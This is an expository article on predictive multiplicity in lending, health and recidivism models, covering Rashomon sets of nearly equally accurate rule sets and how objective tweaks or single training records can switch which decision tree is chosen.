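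Xu expects ties to be common when the reward only marks a final answer as right or wrong, because every way of reaching a right answer then earns the same reward. Both views may be correct for different kinds of reward, since exact ties are rare when rewards are finely graded and common when they are coarse. The training error of a rule set is also coarse. With 1,000 records, it changes in steps of 0.001, so two rule sets of the same length can easily have the same score.

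Xu's theorems show that some small change can switch the policy at a tie, but they don't show that most small changes do. For example, a change that favours the action already chosen has no effect. The theorems also concern exactly optimal policies, which practical training only approximates. Xu acknowledges that the theory leaves out training noise, and suggests that this noise can push a policy back and forth between actions of nearly equal value.

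### What counts as a small change

A change to the objective is small if it moves the scores by little compared with the gap. Even a tiny edit to a number in the objective can move the scores a lot. For example, Xu discusses a training method by Aggarwal and Welleck in which a language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. Missing the length by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

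Weights on different kinds of error need similar care. Suppose that Set C approves 60 loans that go bad and refuses 100 that borrowers would have repaid. Set D approves only 40 bad loans but refuses 200 good ones. If approving a bad loan costs w times as much as refusing a good one, the total costs are

cost of Set C = 60w + 100

cost of Set D = 40w + 200

The two sets tie when w is 5, the ratio in the German credit example. At 4.9, Set C has the lower total, 394 to 396. At 5.1, Set D does, 404 to 406. A lender whose estimate of the ratio could be wrong by 2% can't tell which set is better, yet the choice determines whether the lender refuses 100 or 200 creditworthy applicants.

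Redefining the outcome can look like an even smaller change. A lender that predicts "default" has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Target Multiplicity*). Lowering the threshold from three months to two keeps the name of the outcome but changes the label of every borrower who missed exactly two months.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for programmes offering extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The two aims seem similar because care for sicker patients usually costs more.

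But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against its own objective would not have revealed the problem.

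The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and another predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They compared the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model:

| In the top 3% | Model of total costs | Model of chronic conditions |
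|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients' costs | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| Share of Black patients | 14.1% | 26.7% |

The models' predictive performance differed most in the share of costs. The share of Black patients nearly doubled, even though the models' predictions were highly correlated.

Cost and illness are different outcomes, so replacing one with the other can change a model's score a lot, even though the wording of the objective barely changes. The switch here did not come from a tie between rules. The 2d condition doesn't rule out a switch when the score can change this much. A high correlation between predictions doesn't rule one out either, because two rankings can match for most patients and still have different people in the top 3%.

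Watson-Daniels and colleagues later analysed a partly synthetic version of the data, released by the original researchers. They compared how the selection of patients could change if a hospital used a slightly less accurate model of the same outcome, or if it averaged the predictions for the three outcomes and changed the weights. Changing the weights could displace many more of the selected patients.

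The comparison is somewhat uneven because the weights could shift entirely from one outcome to another, while the models of a single outcome had to be nearly as good as the best one. Even so, a sizeable group of patients was selected under every weighting. The hospital could justify selecting these patients without first deciding which outcome was the right one.

Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a poor choice of outcome early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a measure called AEquity on health insurance claims and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the less biased outcome.

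### When a switch is harmless and when it is predictable

Switching between two nearly tied rule sets barely changes the objective. The switch is harmless if both sets make the same decisions and nobody relies on how the rules are written. It is also harmless if the objective includes everything that matters to the people who use the rules and the people who are affected by them.

In the penalty example, a λ of 0.01 means that removing three rules is worth 30 more errors in 1,000 loans. A lender who accepts that trade-off has no reason to prefer either set when the two tie. But if someone chose 0.01 only because it was a round number, the lender may make 30 more wrong decisions without a good reason.

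Xu proves a related result about rewards that leave something out. Suppose several actions are equally good under the training reward, but the missing part of the reward would favour one of them over the policy's usual choice. The policy is then optimal in training but falls short of the full reward, provided the agent reaches the situation where those actions are available. A score gap can't reveal this shortfall, because the gap is calculated from the same incomplete reward. For a lender, the missing part might be which applicants it refuses. For Turney's engineers, it was whether the rules pointed to the causes of low yield.

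A lender who knows the competing scores can predict a switch. Set A and Set B tie when

λ = (error of Set A − error of Set B) / (rules in Set B − rules in Set A)

which is 0.030 / 3, or 0.010. With a penalty of 0.005, the lender can revise it slightly without replacing the rules. With a penalty of 0.0099, even a small upward revision is likely to replace them.

A lender who is unsure of the right penalty can run a learner that finds the rule set with the lowest score, once at the smallest penalty the lender considers reasonable and once at the largest. If both runs return the same rule set, it also has the lowest score at every penalty in between, because each candidate's score is a straight-line function of the penalty. The same check works for the cost ratio w, since each score is also a straight-line function of w.

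When the wording changes, such a calculation isn't possible until someone has collected the new outcome and scored the candidates against it. Even when only a single number changes, any rule set within 2d of the current best can replace it, not just the runner-up. A lender who wants to know which rules might come next therefore has to find all the candidates in that range.

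## How many different rule sets score almost equally well

The candidates that could replace the current best rule set belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set: all models of a given kind whose score lies within a stated tolerance of the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for decision trees as

R(ε) = all trees t with score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × score(best tree)

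In the lender's example with a penalty of 0.0099 per rule, Set B has the lowest (best) score, 0.2094. A tolerance of 2% puts the limit at 0.2136, so Set A (0.2097) and the five-rule set (0.2115) also qualify. Other researchers add a fixed amount to the best score instead of a percentage. A tolerance of 0.02 can therefore mean about 4 extra errors in 1,000 loans if it is a percentage of the best score, and 20 if it is a fixed amount.

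Many different models can explain the same data about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

### Why the gaps are so small

There are far more possible trees than possible scores. Suppose the records have ten yes/no features, and each branch of a tree tests at most four of them, without repeats. If each leaf predicts the majority outcome of its records, there are about 5.6 × 10¹³ such trees. (Xin and colleagues cite an even larger count, more than 9 × 10²⁰.) With 1,000 records, a tree can make from 0 to 1,000 errors and have from 1 to 16 leaves, so there are at most 16,016 different scores. On average, at least 3.5 billion trees share each score.

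Most of those trees are poor, so the average does not measure how many score close to the best. That number depends on the data, and three conditions increase it.

Correlated features are one reason many rule sets score almost equally well. Replacing a feature with one that nearly always matches it hardly changes the error rate. If a tree has three questions and each has two close substitutes, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of nearly the same tree. Turney's chip plants were an extreme case, because many measurements rose and fell together.

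Noisy outcomes also enlarge the set. In the earlier table of 1,000 loans, half of the borrowers who met only condition A failed to repay, and so did half of those who met only condition B. Refusing either group produces as many errors as approving it, so all four ways of treating the two groups misclassify 300 loans. Ten evenly split groups would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally accurate ways of deciding. When the tolerance is a percentage of the best score, noise also loosens the tolerance, because more errors raise that score. A tolerance of 5% permits 2.5 extra errors in 1,000 if the best score is 0.05, but 15 if it is 0.30.

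Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases lie in a region where both outcomes are equally common, so no model can do better than guessing there. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and the seed, and the trees mostly made the same predictions even in that region. When they drew new records for every tree, the trees split almost evenly on those cases, which shows that the earlier agreement came from chance patterns in the shared sample.

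Limited data has a similar effect, because many rules fit well by luck. Turney's engineers sometimes had only ten independent batches and several hundred candidate features. Suppose 300 yes/no features are unrelated to the yield, and each matches a batch's outcome with probability 1/2. The probability that a given feature, or its opposite, predicts at least nine of ten batches correctly is 22/1,024, so about six of the 300 will do so by chance.

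Even with more records, a small difference in error rate may be due to chance. If two rule sets disagree on 10% of 1,000 loans, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a lender can't tell from these loans whether a half-point lead is real. The tolerance for treating rule sets as almost equally good should therefore be wider when data is scarce.

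### Listing every good tree

Xin and colleagues wrote a program, TreeFARMS, that finds every tree in the Rashomon set without examining every possible tree. A tree's score is its share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf. TreeFARMS first runs an older program to find the best tree, then multiplies that tree's score by 1 + ε to get the limit for the set. It then builds trees piece by piece and abandons any unfinished tree that can no longer meet the limit.

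Suppose the limit is 0.210 and λ is 0.01. An unfinished tree has three leaves. One is final and misclassifies 150 of 1,000 loans, and the program may still split the other two. If those two made no errors, the score would be 0.150 + 0.030 = 0.180, so the tree passes this check.

But some loans in the unfinished leaves may have identical features and different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so the loans with the less common outcome in each such group count as unavoidable errors. If this adds 40 errors, the lowest possible score is 0.220, and the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it. If it adds 25, the lowest possible score is 0.205. The tree may stay as it is, but another leaf would raise its lowest possible score to 0.215, so the program does not split it further.

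Storing the trees is the other difficulty. Many subtrees have the same score on the same records, so TreeFARMS groups them and keeps track of which groups can be combined. It can then represent far more trees than it could list one by one.

| Data | Penalty per leaf | Tolerance | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2, an artificial benchmark | 0.01 | 10% of the best score | about 10⁸ |
| COMPAS, in Xin and colleagues | 0.005 | 15% of the best score | about 10¹² |
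| COMPAS, in Frohnapfel and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.05 added to the best score | over 2 million |

COMPAS here means the criminal records from Broward County, not the proprietary tool. The counts for this dataset differ enormously, although a tolerance of 0.05 is about 13% of the best score in the third row. The lower penalty probably explains much of the difference because it allows larger trees, but the two teams may also have coded the records differently.

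A set of a million trees can contain far fewer than a million ways of deciding. For example, the two trees that test A first and B first refuse the same applicants but count as two members of the set. The tolerance can also be wide. The best tree of Frohnapfel and colleagues had three leaves and an accuracy of 65.4%, while giving everyone the more common answer would be right about 54% of the time. Another three-leaf tree could be in the set with an accuracy of 60.4%, even though its advantage over giving everyone that answer would be over 40% smaller than the best tree's.

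Ordinary training reveals little of this variety. On Monk2, TreeFARMS took about 46 seconds to find its 10⁸ trees. In that time, a program that samples trees at random, favoring those that fit well, found 488 distinct trees. Retraining on many subsets of the data produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from sampling and retraining scored too poorly to belong to the set that TreeFARMS found.

The full list also shows which features the good trees need. In a survey about accepting discount coupons for bars, answers about how often people went to bars were the most important features in every good tree. In the COMPAS data, features about prior offences were very important in some good trees, but other good trees may not have relied on them.

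Xin and colleagues also prove a result about missing records. If someone removes k of n records, the new best tree already belongs to the old Rashomon set, provided that

ε ≥ 2k / (n × best score)

This is the 2d condition with d equal to k/n. For 1,000 loans and a best score of 0.20, a tolerance of 1% covers removing any one loan, and 10% covers removing any ten. When the researchers removed 1% of the records from a survey about restaurant coupons, trees that had scored well usually still did, but the best tree could change.

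Changing the objective can also change which member of the set scores best. In one example, a single leaf that gave everyone the same answer scored best on plain accuracy, while a six-leaf tree scored best on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the error rates for the two outcomes.

Complete lists of good models are possible only for some kinds of model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) mentions linear models as well as sparse trees. The good linear models form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting one. For most other kinds, researchers train a collection of models and keep those that are accurate enough. Such a collection can prove that good models disagree about a person, but even if all its models agree, a good model outside it might not.

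### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Take two models that each misclassify 100 of 1,000 loans. They disagree about a loan exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If they share b errors, the first is wrong alone on 100 − b loans and the second is wrong alone on another 100 − b:

number of disagreements = 200 − 2b

Suppose two models each predict whether 1,000 loans will be repaid, and each is wrong about 100 of them. Both have a 10% error rate, but they can disagree on up to 200 loans, or 20%, which is the sum of their error rates. This maximum occurs when they share no errors, and they agree on every loan only when they make the same 100 errors.

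*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extends this count to any number of models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, each of them disagrees with each of the K − r models that are right, which makes r(K − r) disagreeing pairs. With ten models, one wrong model creates 9 pairs, two create 16 and three create 21. Each further error on the same person adds fewer pairs than the last, so disagreement is greatest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over different people.

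Let μ be K times the average error rate, which is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Singh and Castillo prove that

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Average agreement is Cooper and colleagues' self-consistency measure, calculated over a fixed collection of models and averaged over people. For two models with 10% error, μ and δ are both 0.2, so the formula gives 1 − (0.36 − 0.16) / 1 = 0.80, the same as the simple count.

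For ten models with 10% error, μ is 1 and δ is 0, so the bound is 1 − 9/45, which is again 0.80. In this worst case, every person gets one wrong answer and nine right ones. Two randomly chosen models agree 80% of the time, but the models aren't unanimous about anyone. Average agreement and the share of unanimous decisions can therefore differ widely for the same set of models.

The bound applies to any finite collection of models. If the models come from a Rashomon set defined by error rate, their average error can't exceed the best error plus the tolerance. A lender can therefore calculate the guarantee before finding a second model.

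### The RisCanvi scoring systems

Singh and Castillo compared the bound with results from a real application. RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to support decisions about parole, sentence conditions and rehabilitation. It draws on 43 features, such as age at the first offence, level of education and conflicts with other inmates. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and labelled each by whether the person returned to prison for a new crime committed within five years.

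They then trained their own scoring systems, which give a whole number of points for each feature and predict reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. People can read a scoring system and check it by hand, much as they would a list of if-then statements. The researchers did not allow negative points for any risk factor, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise someone's score.

Ten runs, each with a different seed, first searched for the most accurate system. Starting from each result, a second search looked for systems whose training error was within 0.01 of that result's but whose error rates differed less between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Together, the searches produced 78 systems, which assigned widely varying numbers of points to the same feature.

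Singh and Castillo tested the 78 systems on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen systems gave the same prediction for the average person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The other 30% or so account for all of the disagreement, so two random systems disagree about one of them roughly 30% of the time. These people mostly had scores close to the threshold, and they are the ones affected by the researchers' proposal to use each person's lowest score.

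The result is much better than the worst case. The systems that the second search started from misclassified about 35% of the people released in 2019. If the 78 systems had the same error rate, the bound would guarantee average agreement of only about 54%.

Systems can agree on a wrong prediction. If two typical systems each have a 35% error rate and disagree on 9% of people, the earlier count implies that both would be wrong about roughly 30% of people. Singh and Castillo also attribute the high agreement to overlapping errors. When most systems fail on the same people, switching systems seldom changes a prediction or corrects a mistake.

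### Why COMPAS shows more disagreement

Singh and Castillo contrast their result with earlier studies that found substantial disagreement on benchmark datasets, including COMPAS. They cite Cooper and colleagues and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020). Frohnapfel and colleagues report that, for about 52% of people in the COMPAS records, at least one of the two million trees gave a different prediction from the rest. The share was about 48% for 500 trees that the researchers trained on random subsets with varied settings.

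The corresponding share for RisCanvi is about 30%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A person counts toward the 52% if even one tree among two million gives a different prediction from the rest, and adding models to a collection can only raise this share. To distinguish a single differing model from an even split, Frohnapfel and colleagues also calculate a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common prediction. It ranges from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they are evenly split.

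The number of models is probably not the main reason for the difference, since 500 trees produced nearly as many contested people as two million. The tolerance for the COMPAS trees was five times as wide as for the RisCanvi systems, although the two studies measured it on different scores. The studies also used different kinds of models.

Singh and Castillo suggest another reason, which is that their extra requirements excluded some of the models that would have disagreed. In their systems, each risk factor had to affect the prediction in the expected direction, and differences between groups had to be small. The earlier studies required only accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the requirements and repeating the search.

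Their collection may also understate the disagreement. They searched for systems with small group differences and did not list every system within the tolerance. The solver ran out of time before proving that any of its starting systems was the best. Agreement stayed well above the bound in smaller samples of 5 to 25 systems from the collection, but these samples can't include systems that the search never found. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some other acceptable system would reverse a particular person's prediction. They also warn that results from one prison system may not hold elsewhere.

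### Different features, nearly the same patients

Rules that look different can select almost the same people. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, trained a program on 15 overlapping portions of several medical datasets. The program grows a few small trees and gives each resulting rule a weight. Krishnamoorthy then looked for pairs of rules from different portions that pushed the prediction in the same direction and selected nearly the same patients. To count as a match, both rules had to select at least 75% of the patients selected by at least one of them.

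In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, Krishnamoorthy found 733 such pairs. In one pair, with an overlap of 0.987, both rules used the perimeter of the largest nuclei and the indentations in their outline, but one added the variation in radius, and the other added the variation in area and a product of two further measurements. In another pair, with an overlap of 0.984, one rule used the radius of the largest nuclei where the other used their perimeter. In a heart disease dataset, he found only 32 pairs, and the examples he reports have overlaps above 0.90. He does not say how many pairs he compared, so we can't tell from these counts how common such pairs are.

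This again happens because the features are correlated. The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus all describe its size, so the program can use any of them. All 15 breast cancer models included rules based on the size of the nuclei and the irregularity of their outline, but no exact combination of features appeared in more than three of the models.

Krishnamoorthy also kept the training patients fixed and withheld one feature at a time. One of the original rules required a perimeter of at most 105.95 and limited indentations and the variation in radius. When he withheld a measure of symmetry, which this rule did not use, the program replaced the variation in radius with the variation in area, but the new rule selected exactly the same patients. When he withheld the perimeter, the program used a radius of at most 16.805 and changed some other conditions, and the overlap was 0.857. The two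 cut-offs are almost equivalent, since a circle with a perimeter of 105.95 has a radius of 16.86.

Even when a rule in one model closely matches a rule in another, the models as a whole can disagree. All ten alternative models that Krishnamoorthy selected separated sick from healthy patients almost as well as the originals. But the breast cancer alternatives ranked the patients' risks noticeably differently, and only three of the five heart disease alternatives met his criteria for similar predictions.

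Whether substituting one feature for another matters also depends on what the features measure. A doctor who reads a rule as "large nuclei with an irregular outline" learns much the same from a limit on the radius as from one on the perimeter. In Turney's chip plants, however, two interchangeable measurements could lead engineers to different machines.

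## How one training record can change a decision tree

Most tree-building programs choose one question at a time and never compare whole trees, so they don't measure how many trees would score almost equally well. At any step, a single record can decide which question the program chooses. Each question depends on the ones above it, so when the choice at the top is close, one record can change the rest of the tree.

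### How a greedy program builds a tree

Dwyer (2007), in the master's thesis *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, describes the usual procedure, which starts with all the training records in one group:

1. If every record in the group has the same outcome, make the group a leaf.
2. Otherwise, list the possible splits and score each one.
3. Choose the split with the best score and divide the records accordingly.
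4. Repeat these steps for each new group.

Researchers call this procedure greedy because it chooses the split that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. Most programs also stop splitting when the tree reaches a maximum depth or when a group has too few records to divide. Some then prune the tree by replacing weak branches with leaves.

A common score is the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If a share p of the borrowers in a group defaulted, then

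Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The Gini impurity of a group of borrowers is the probability that two picked at random, with repeats allowed, had different outcomes. It is 0 when all the outcomes match and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The program scores each split by averaging the impurity of the new groups, weighted by their size, and chooses the split with the lowest average.

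### Removing one borrower

Suppose that a lender has records of 100 borrowers, of whom 50 repaid and 50 defaulted. The program can split them by income or by job tenure, the time they have spent in their current job:

| Split | First group | Second group | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | High: 40 repaid, 10 defaulted | Low: 10 repaid, 40 defaulted | 0.3200 |
| Job tenure | Long: 41 repaid, 12 defaulted | Short: 9 repaid, 38 defaulted | 0.3312 |

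Both income groups have an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The tenure groups have impurities of 0.3503 and 0.3096, and the weighted average is 0.3312. The program therefore splits on income first.

Now remove one borrower who had a low income and a long tenure, and who defaulted. This record supported the income split, because most people in the low-income group defaulted. It counted against the tenure split, because most people in the long-tenure group repaid. Without it, the scores are:

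| Split | First group | Second group | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | High: 40 repaid, 10 defaulted | Low: 10 repaid, 39 defaulted | 0.32241 |
| Job tenure | Long: 41 repaid, 11 defaulted | Short: 9 repaid, 38 defaulted | 0.32222 |

Tenure now has the lower impurity, so the program asks about tenure first. The effect on the rest of the tree depends on how the two features overlap. Suppose the remaining 99 borrowers divide as follows:

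| | Long tenure | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 34 repaid, 5 defaulted | 6 repaid, 5 defaulted |
| Low income | 7 repaid, 6 defaulted | 3 repaid, 33 defaulted |

If each tree has only one split, the old tree refuses everyone with a low income and the new one refuses everyone with a short tenure. Each misclassifies 20 of the 99 borrowers, but the two trees classify 24 of the 99 differently.

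If the tree continues, the program chooses the next question using a different group of borrowers. The low-income branch holds 49 borrowers and the short-tenure branch holds 47, but only 36 are in both. Loan size might separate good loans from bad ones among the 13 low-income borrowers with a long tenure, which could make it the best next question in the low-income branch. Those 13 are not in the short-tenure branch, so a different question may be best there. The same thing can happen at each further level.

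Later splits can also cancel the effect of the change. If the old tree splits on income and then on tenure in both branches, and the new tree splits on tenure and then on income in both, the two trees end with the same four groups and make the same decisions. They differ only in the order of their splits, like the earlier two trees, where one started with A and the other with B.

If deleting a record leaves the first question unchanged, less of the tree can change. Each record follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, so removing it can affect only the questions on that path and those below the first question that changes.

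### A change of this kind in medical records

Dwyer found a real example in a dataset of 142 lymph node examinations. He used C4.5, a standard greedy program, to distinguish metastases from malignant lymphoma. With 106 training records, C4.5 produced a tree with five questions, the first about the number of nodes. When he added one randomly chosen record, it produced a tree with nine questions, the first about changes in the node, that used twice as many features. A doctor who assumed that the first question was about the most important sign of disease would have drawn a different conclusion from each tree.

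Dwyer repeated the test with each of the other 35 unused records, and 27 of them also changed the tree. Yet the whole exercise produced only six distinct trees. This suggests that the program was switching between a few closely matched alternatives, as in the borrower example, rather than building an entirely new tree for each record.

C4.5 measures impurity by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, argue that this makes splits more sensitive to rare outcomes. The rarer an outcome is, the more a small change in its frequency affects the entropy, while the effect on the Gini impurity stays limited. This can't fully explain C4.5's instability, because Dwyer found that C4.5 became more stable with a third measure, 2√(p(1 − p)), which reacts even more strongly to rare outcomes than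 entropy does.

### How large a change a split can withstand

In the doctoral dissertation *Instability of Decision Tree Classification Algorithms*, Li (2001) developed a way to measure how close a split is to being replaced by another. Li and Belford (2002) presented the theory in a conference paper of the same title. Their theorems relate the size of a change in the training data to whether the best split changes. They define the relative sensitivity between two splits as the smallest change in the data that may reverse which split is better. In the borrower example, that change is one record.

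Li suggests using such a measure to judge how far to trust a rule and how long it is likely to last. If one record can change the first question, a lender that adds ten loans to its records each week should not expect that question to last long. But the measure describes the worst case. In the borrower example, only a few kinds of record change the first question. Removing a defaulter with a low income and a short tenure would affect both splits in nearly the same way, so the tree would still ask about income first.

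### Why an exact search does not remove the problem

A greedy program chooses each split without considering later ones. Looking one level ahead before choosing each split might make the tree more stable. Dwyer reports that earlier research by Murthy and Salzberg found that trees built this way were about as accurate and as large as greedy ones, and sometimes worse. That research did not measure stability.

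An exact search finds the tree with the lowest score. It can choose a first question that scores slightly worse on its own if the whole tree scores better. But it still returns only one tree, and that tree's score may be only slightly lower than the next best tree's.

Suppose that all the trees under comparison have the same size and that the score is the number of training errors. The best tree makes E errors and the runner-up makes E + g. Deleting a record can have one of three effects on this gap:

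- The gap falls by one if only the runner-up was wrong about the record.
- The gap rises by one if only the best tree was wrong about it.
- The gap stays the same if both trees were right or both were wrong.

After k deletions, the gap is therefore at least g − k. The runner-up can tie the best tree after g deletions, but overtaking it takes at least g + 1. Every other tree starts at least as far behind, so none can overtake the best tree with fewer deletions.

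In the borrower example, among trees with a single question, the income tree makes 20 errors on the 100 borrowers and the tenure tree makes 21, so g is 1. Removing one low-income defaulter with a long tenure leaves both trees with 20 errors, so an exact search has to break a tie. Removing a second such borrower gives the tenure tree fewer errors. The greedy program, by contrast, switched after one deletion because the tenure split then had the lower Gini impurity.

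Experiments also suggest that exact or near-exact methods only partly reduce the problem. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) examines trees that predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. In simulations where the researchers knew the true tree, they changed the training data and compared trees optimised as a whole with greedy ones. The changes affected both in similar ways, but the optimised trees were generally slightly more stable because they were more consistently close to the true tree. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) likewise describes optimal trees as more stable than greedy ones but still unstable.

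### Chosen and random deletions

The limit of g + 1 deletions assumes that someone picks the most damaging records. Losing records at random is much less likely to change which tree is best.

Suppose the best tree and the runner-up disagree on about 10% of 10,000 training records. Only the runner-up is wrong on 503 records and only the best tree is wrong on 498, so the runner-up makes five more errors. Someone who knows both trees can put the runner-up ahead by deleting six of the 503 records. If six records are lost at random, the probability that all six are among those 503 is about one in 60 million.

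If 200 records go missing at random, the gap falls by only 0.1 on average, because the deletions mostly cancel out. But the result varies from one set of deletions to another, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The factor of 0.98 is included because no record can go missing twice. The runner-up moves ahead if the gap falls by six or more, which has a probability of about 11% under a normal approximation.

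That figure is for one rival. If there were 20 rivals, each with an independent 11% chance of moving ahead, the probability that at least one would do so is about 90%. In practice, rivals that produce similar decisions gain and lose together, so the probability is lower, though it is still likely to be well above 11% when the rivals are varied. A greedy program may have to compare a very large number of rivals. In Hara and Yoshida's experiments, the program could choose from 500 cut-offs for each feature, so a dataset with ten features offered 5,000 possible splits at each point in the tree.

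A tree's decision about a particular case can stay the same even if a deliberate attack on the training data changes the tree. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) describes a program, Antidote, that tries to prove this for one case at a time. For one image of a handwritten seven, it proved that a decision tree would still recognise the digit even if an attacker had contributed up to 192 of the training records. The proof took 90 seconds and applies only to that image. Checking the same result by retraining would have meant training about 10⁴³² trees.

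### How much ordinary trees change in experiments

Breiman (2001) reported that he could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. He described this as a "skip from one model to another" when many models have similar errors. He did not say which data he used or how often the tree changed, so we cannot tell from his report how common such changes are.

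Hara and Yoshida tested this more systematically on eight datasets. They trained on samples of 1,000 records for six datasets and on 436 and 491 records for two small ones. For tree depth, they chose the setting at which the greedy program was most accurate, which was from one to ten levels of questions. They then randomly removed anywhere from one record to 30% of the sample, 100 times for each setting, and compared the new trees with the original. They kept the random seed the same, so different random choices during training could not explain the changes.

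The clearest figures come from a breast cancer dataset of 436 records. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the records, about 44, were removed. The greedy program returned the original tree in only 10 trials and a different tree in the other 90. The original was still the most common result, since no other tree appeared more than six times. Of the two next most common trees, one differed drastically from the original and the other was much closer to it.

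This counts any difference in the tree as a change, even a small one near the bottom, and doesn't show how many patients would have received a different prediction. Removing 10% of the records also alters the data much more than removing one. Dwyer's lymph node example is better evidence about single records, though it concerns only one small dataset.

Rayegan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a program chooses which records to learn from. Their 127 problems came from software engineering, where testing a configuration may mean running a whole system. The program therefore learns from few results, and a different seed can change which ones. Across 12,700 test cases, 20 runs with the default settings gave sufficiently similar predictions in 364 cases, or about 3%. Better settings raised this to 13.7%, but the trees varied as much in structure as before.

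These figures are low partly because the runs had to agree as a group and the training records could differ greatly between runs. A lender can't use the figures to predict how much its tree will change when it deletes one loan. They do show that predictions can become more consistent even if the written rules don't.

### Leaf noise and structural change

A deleted record can change a prediction even if all the questions stay the same. In the borrower example, 40 of the 50 people in the low-income group defaulted, so the first tree gives a low-income applicant an 80% probability of default. If the program had kept the income question after the deletion, the probability would have fallen to 39/49, or 79.6%. But the program switched to the tenure question, so an applicant with a low income and a long tenure now belongs to the long-tenure group, where the probability is 11/52, or 21%.

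Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, separates these two effects. Past outcomes are partly a matter of luck. A borrower with a 30% chance of default may or may not have defaulted, and the records show only the outcome that occurred. Cavus asks how much a prediction would vary if the same borrowers' outcomes had turned out differently.

The first component, leaf regret, is the variation within a fixed leaf. If the true probability in a leaf is p and the leaf holds n records, then

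leaf regret = p(1 − p) / n

The square root of this variance gives the typical error. With p = 0.3, the typical error is about 10 percentage points for 20 records and about 3 for 200. The second component, structural regret, is the variation that arises because different outcomes can produce a different tree. Cavus adds the average leaf regret and the structural regret to get the total variation in a person's prediction.

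To test the idea, Cavus estimated each person's probability with a simple statistical model, used these probabilities to generate 200 sets of outcomes, and trained trees on them. The sum of the two components closely matched the observed variation. On three financial datasets, the structural component was much larger:

| Dataset | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.34 |
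| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 6.96 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.67 |

For the home-equity loans, a structural regret of 0.0105 corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 percentage points in an applicant's predicted probability, which could easily move the applicant across a lender's threshold.

The ratios probably overstate the difference somewhat. Cavus's procedure estimates structural regret by training trees on bootstrap samples and measuring how much their predictions vary, which already includes leaf noise. If the figures in the table come from this procedure, subtracting the leaf regret lowers the ratios to about 14, 6 and 12. The formula for leaf regret can also underestimate it for small leaves. If a leaf holds three borrowers who all repaid, the estimated p is 0 and so is the estimated leaf regret, although three records are weak evidence about the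 next borrower.

Even after the subtraction, structural change is the larger component in all three datasets. But Cavus redrew the outcomes of the whole dataset, which is a far larger change than deleting a single record. The results show which source of instability is larger when the data vary substantially, but they don't show how often one record will cause either kind of change.

### How sample size and depth matter

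More data helps if one tree really is better than its rivals. In the earlier example, the best tree was 5 errors ahead on 10,000 records, and losing 2% of the records at random put the runner-up ahead about 11% of the time. With 100,000 records and the same rates of error and disagreement, the lead would grow to 50 errors, but the typical change in the lead from losing 2% at random would grow only from 4.4 to 14 errors. The runner-up would then move ahead about 0.02% of the time.

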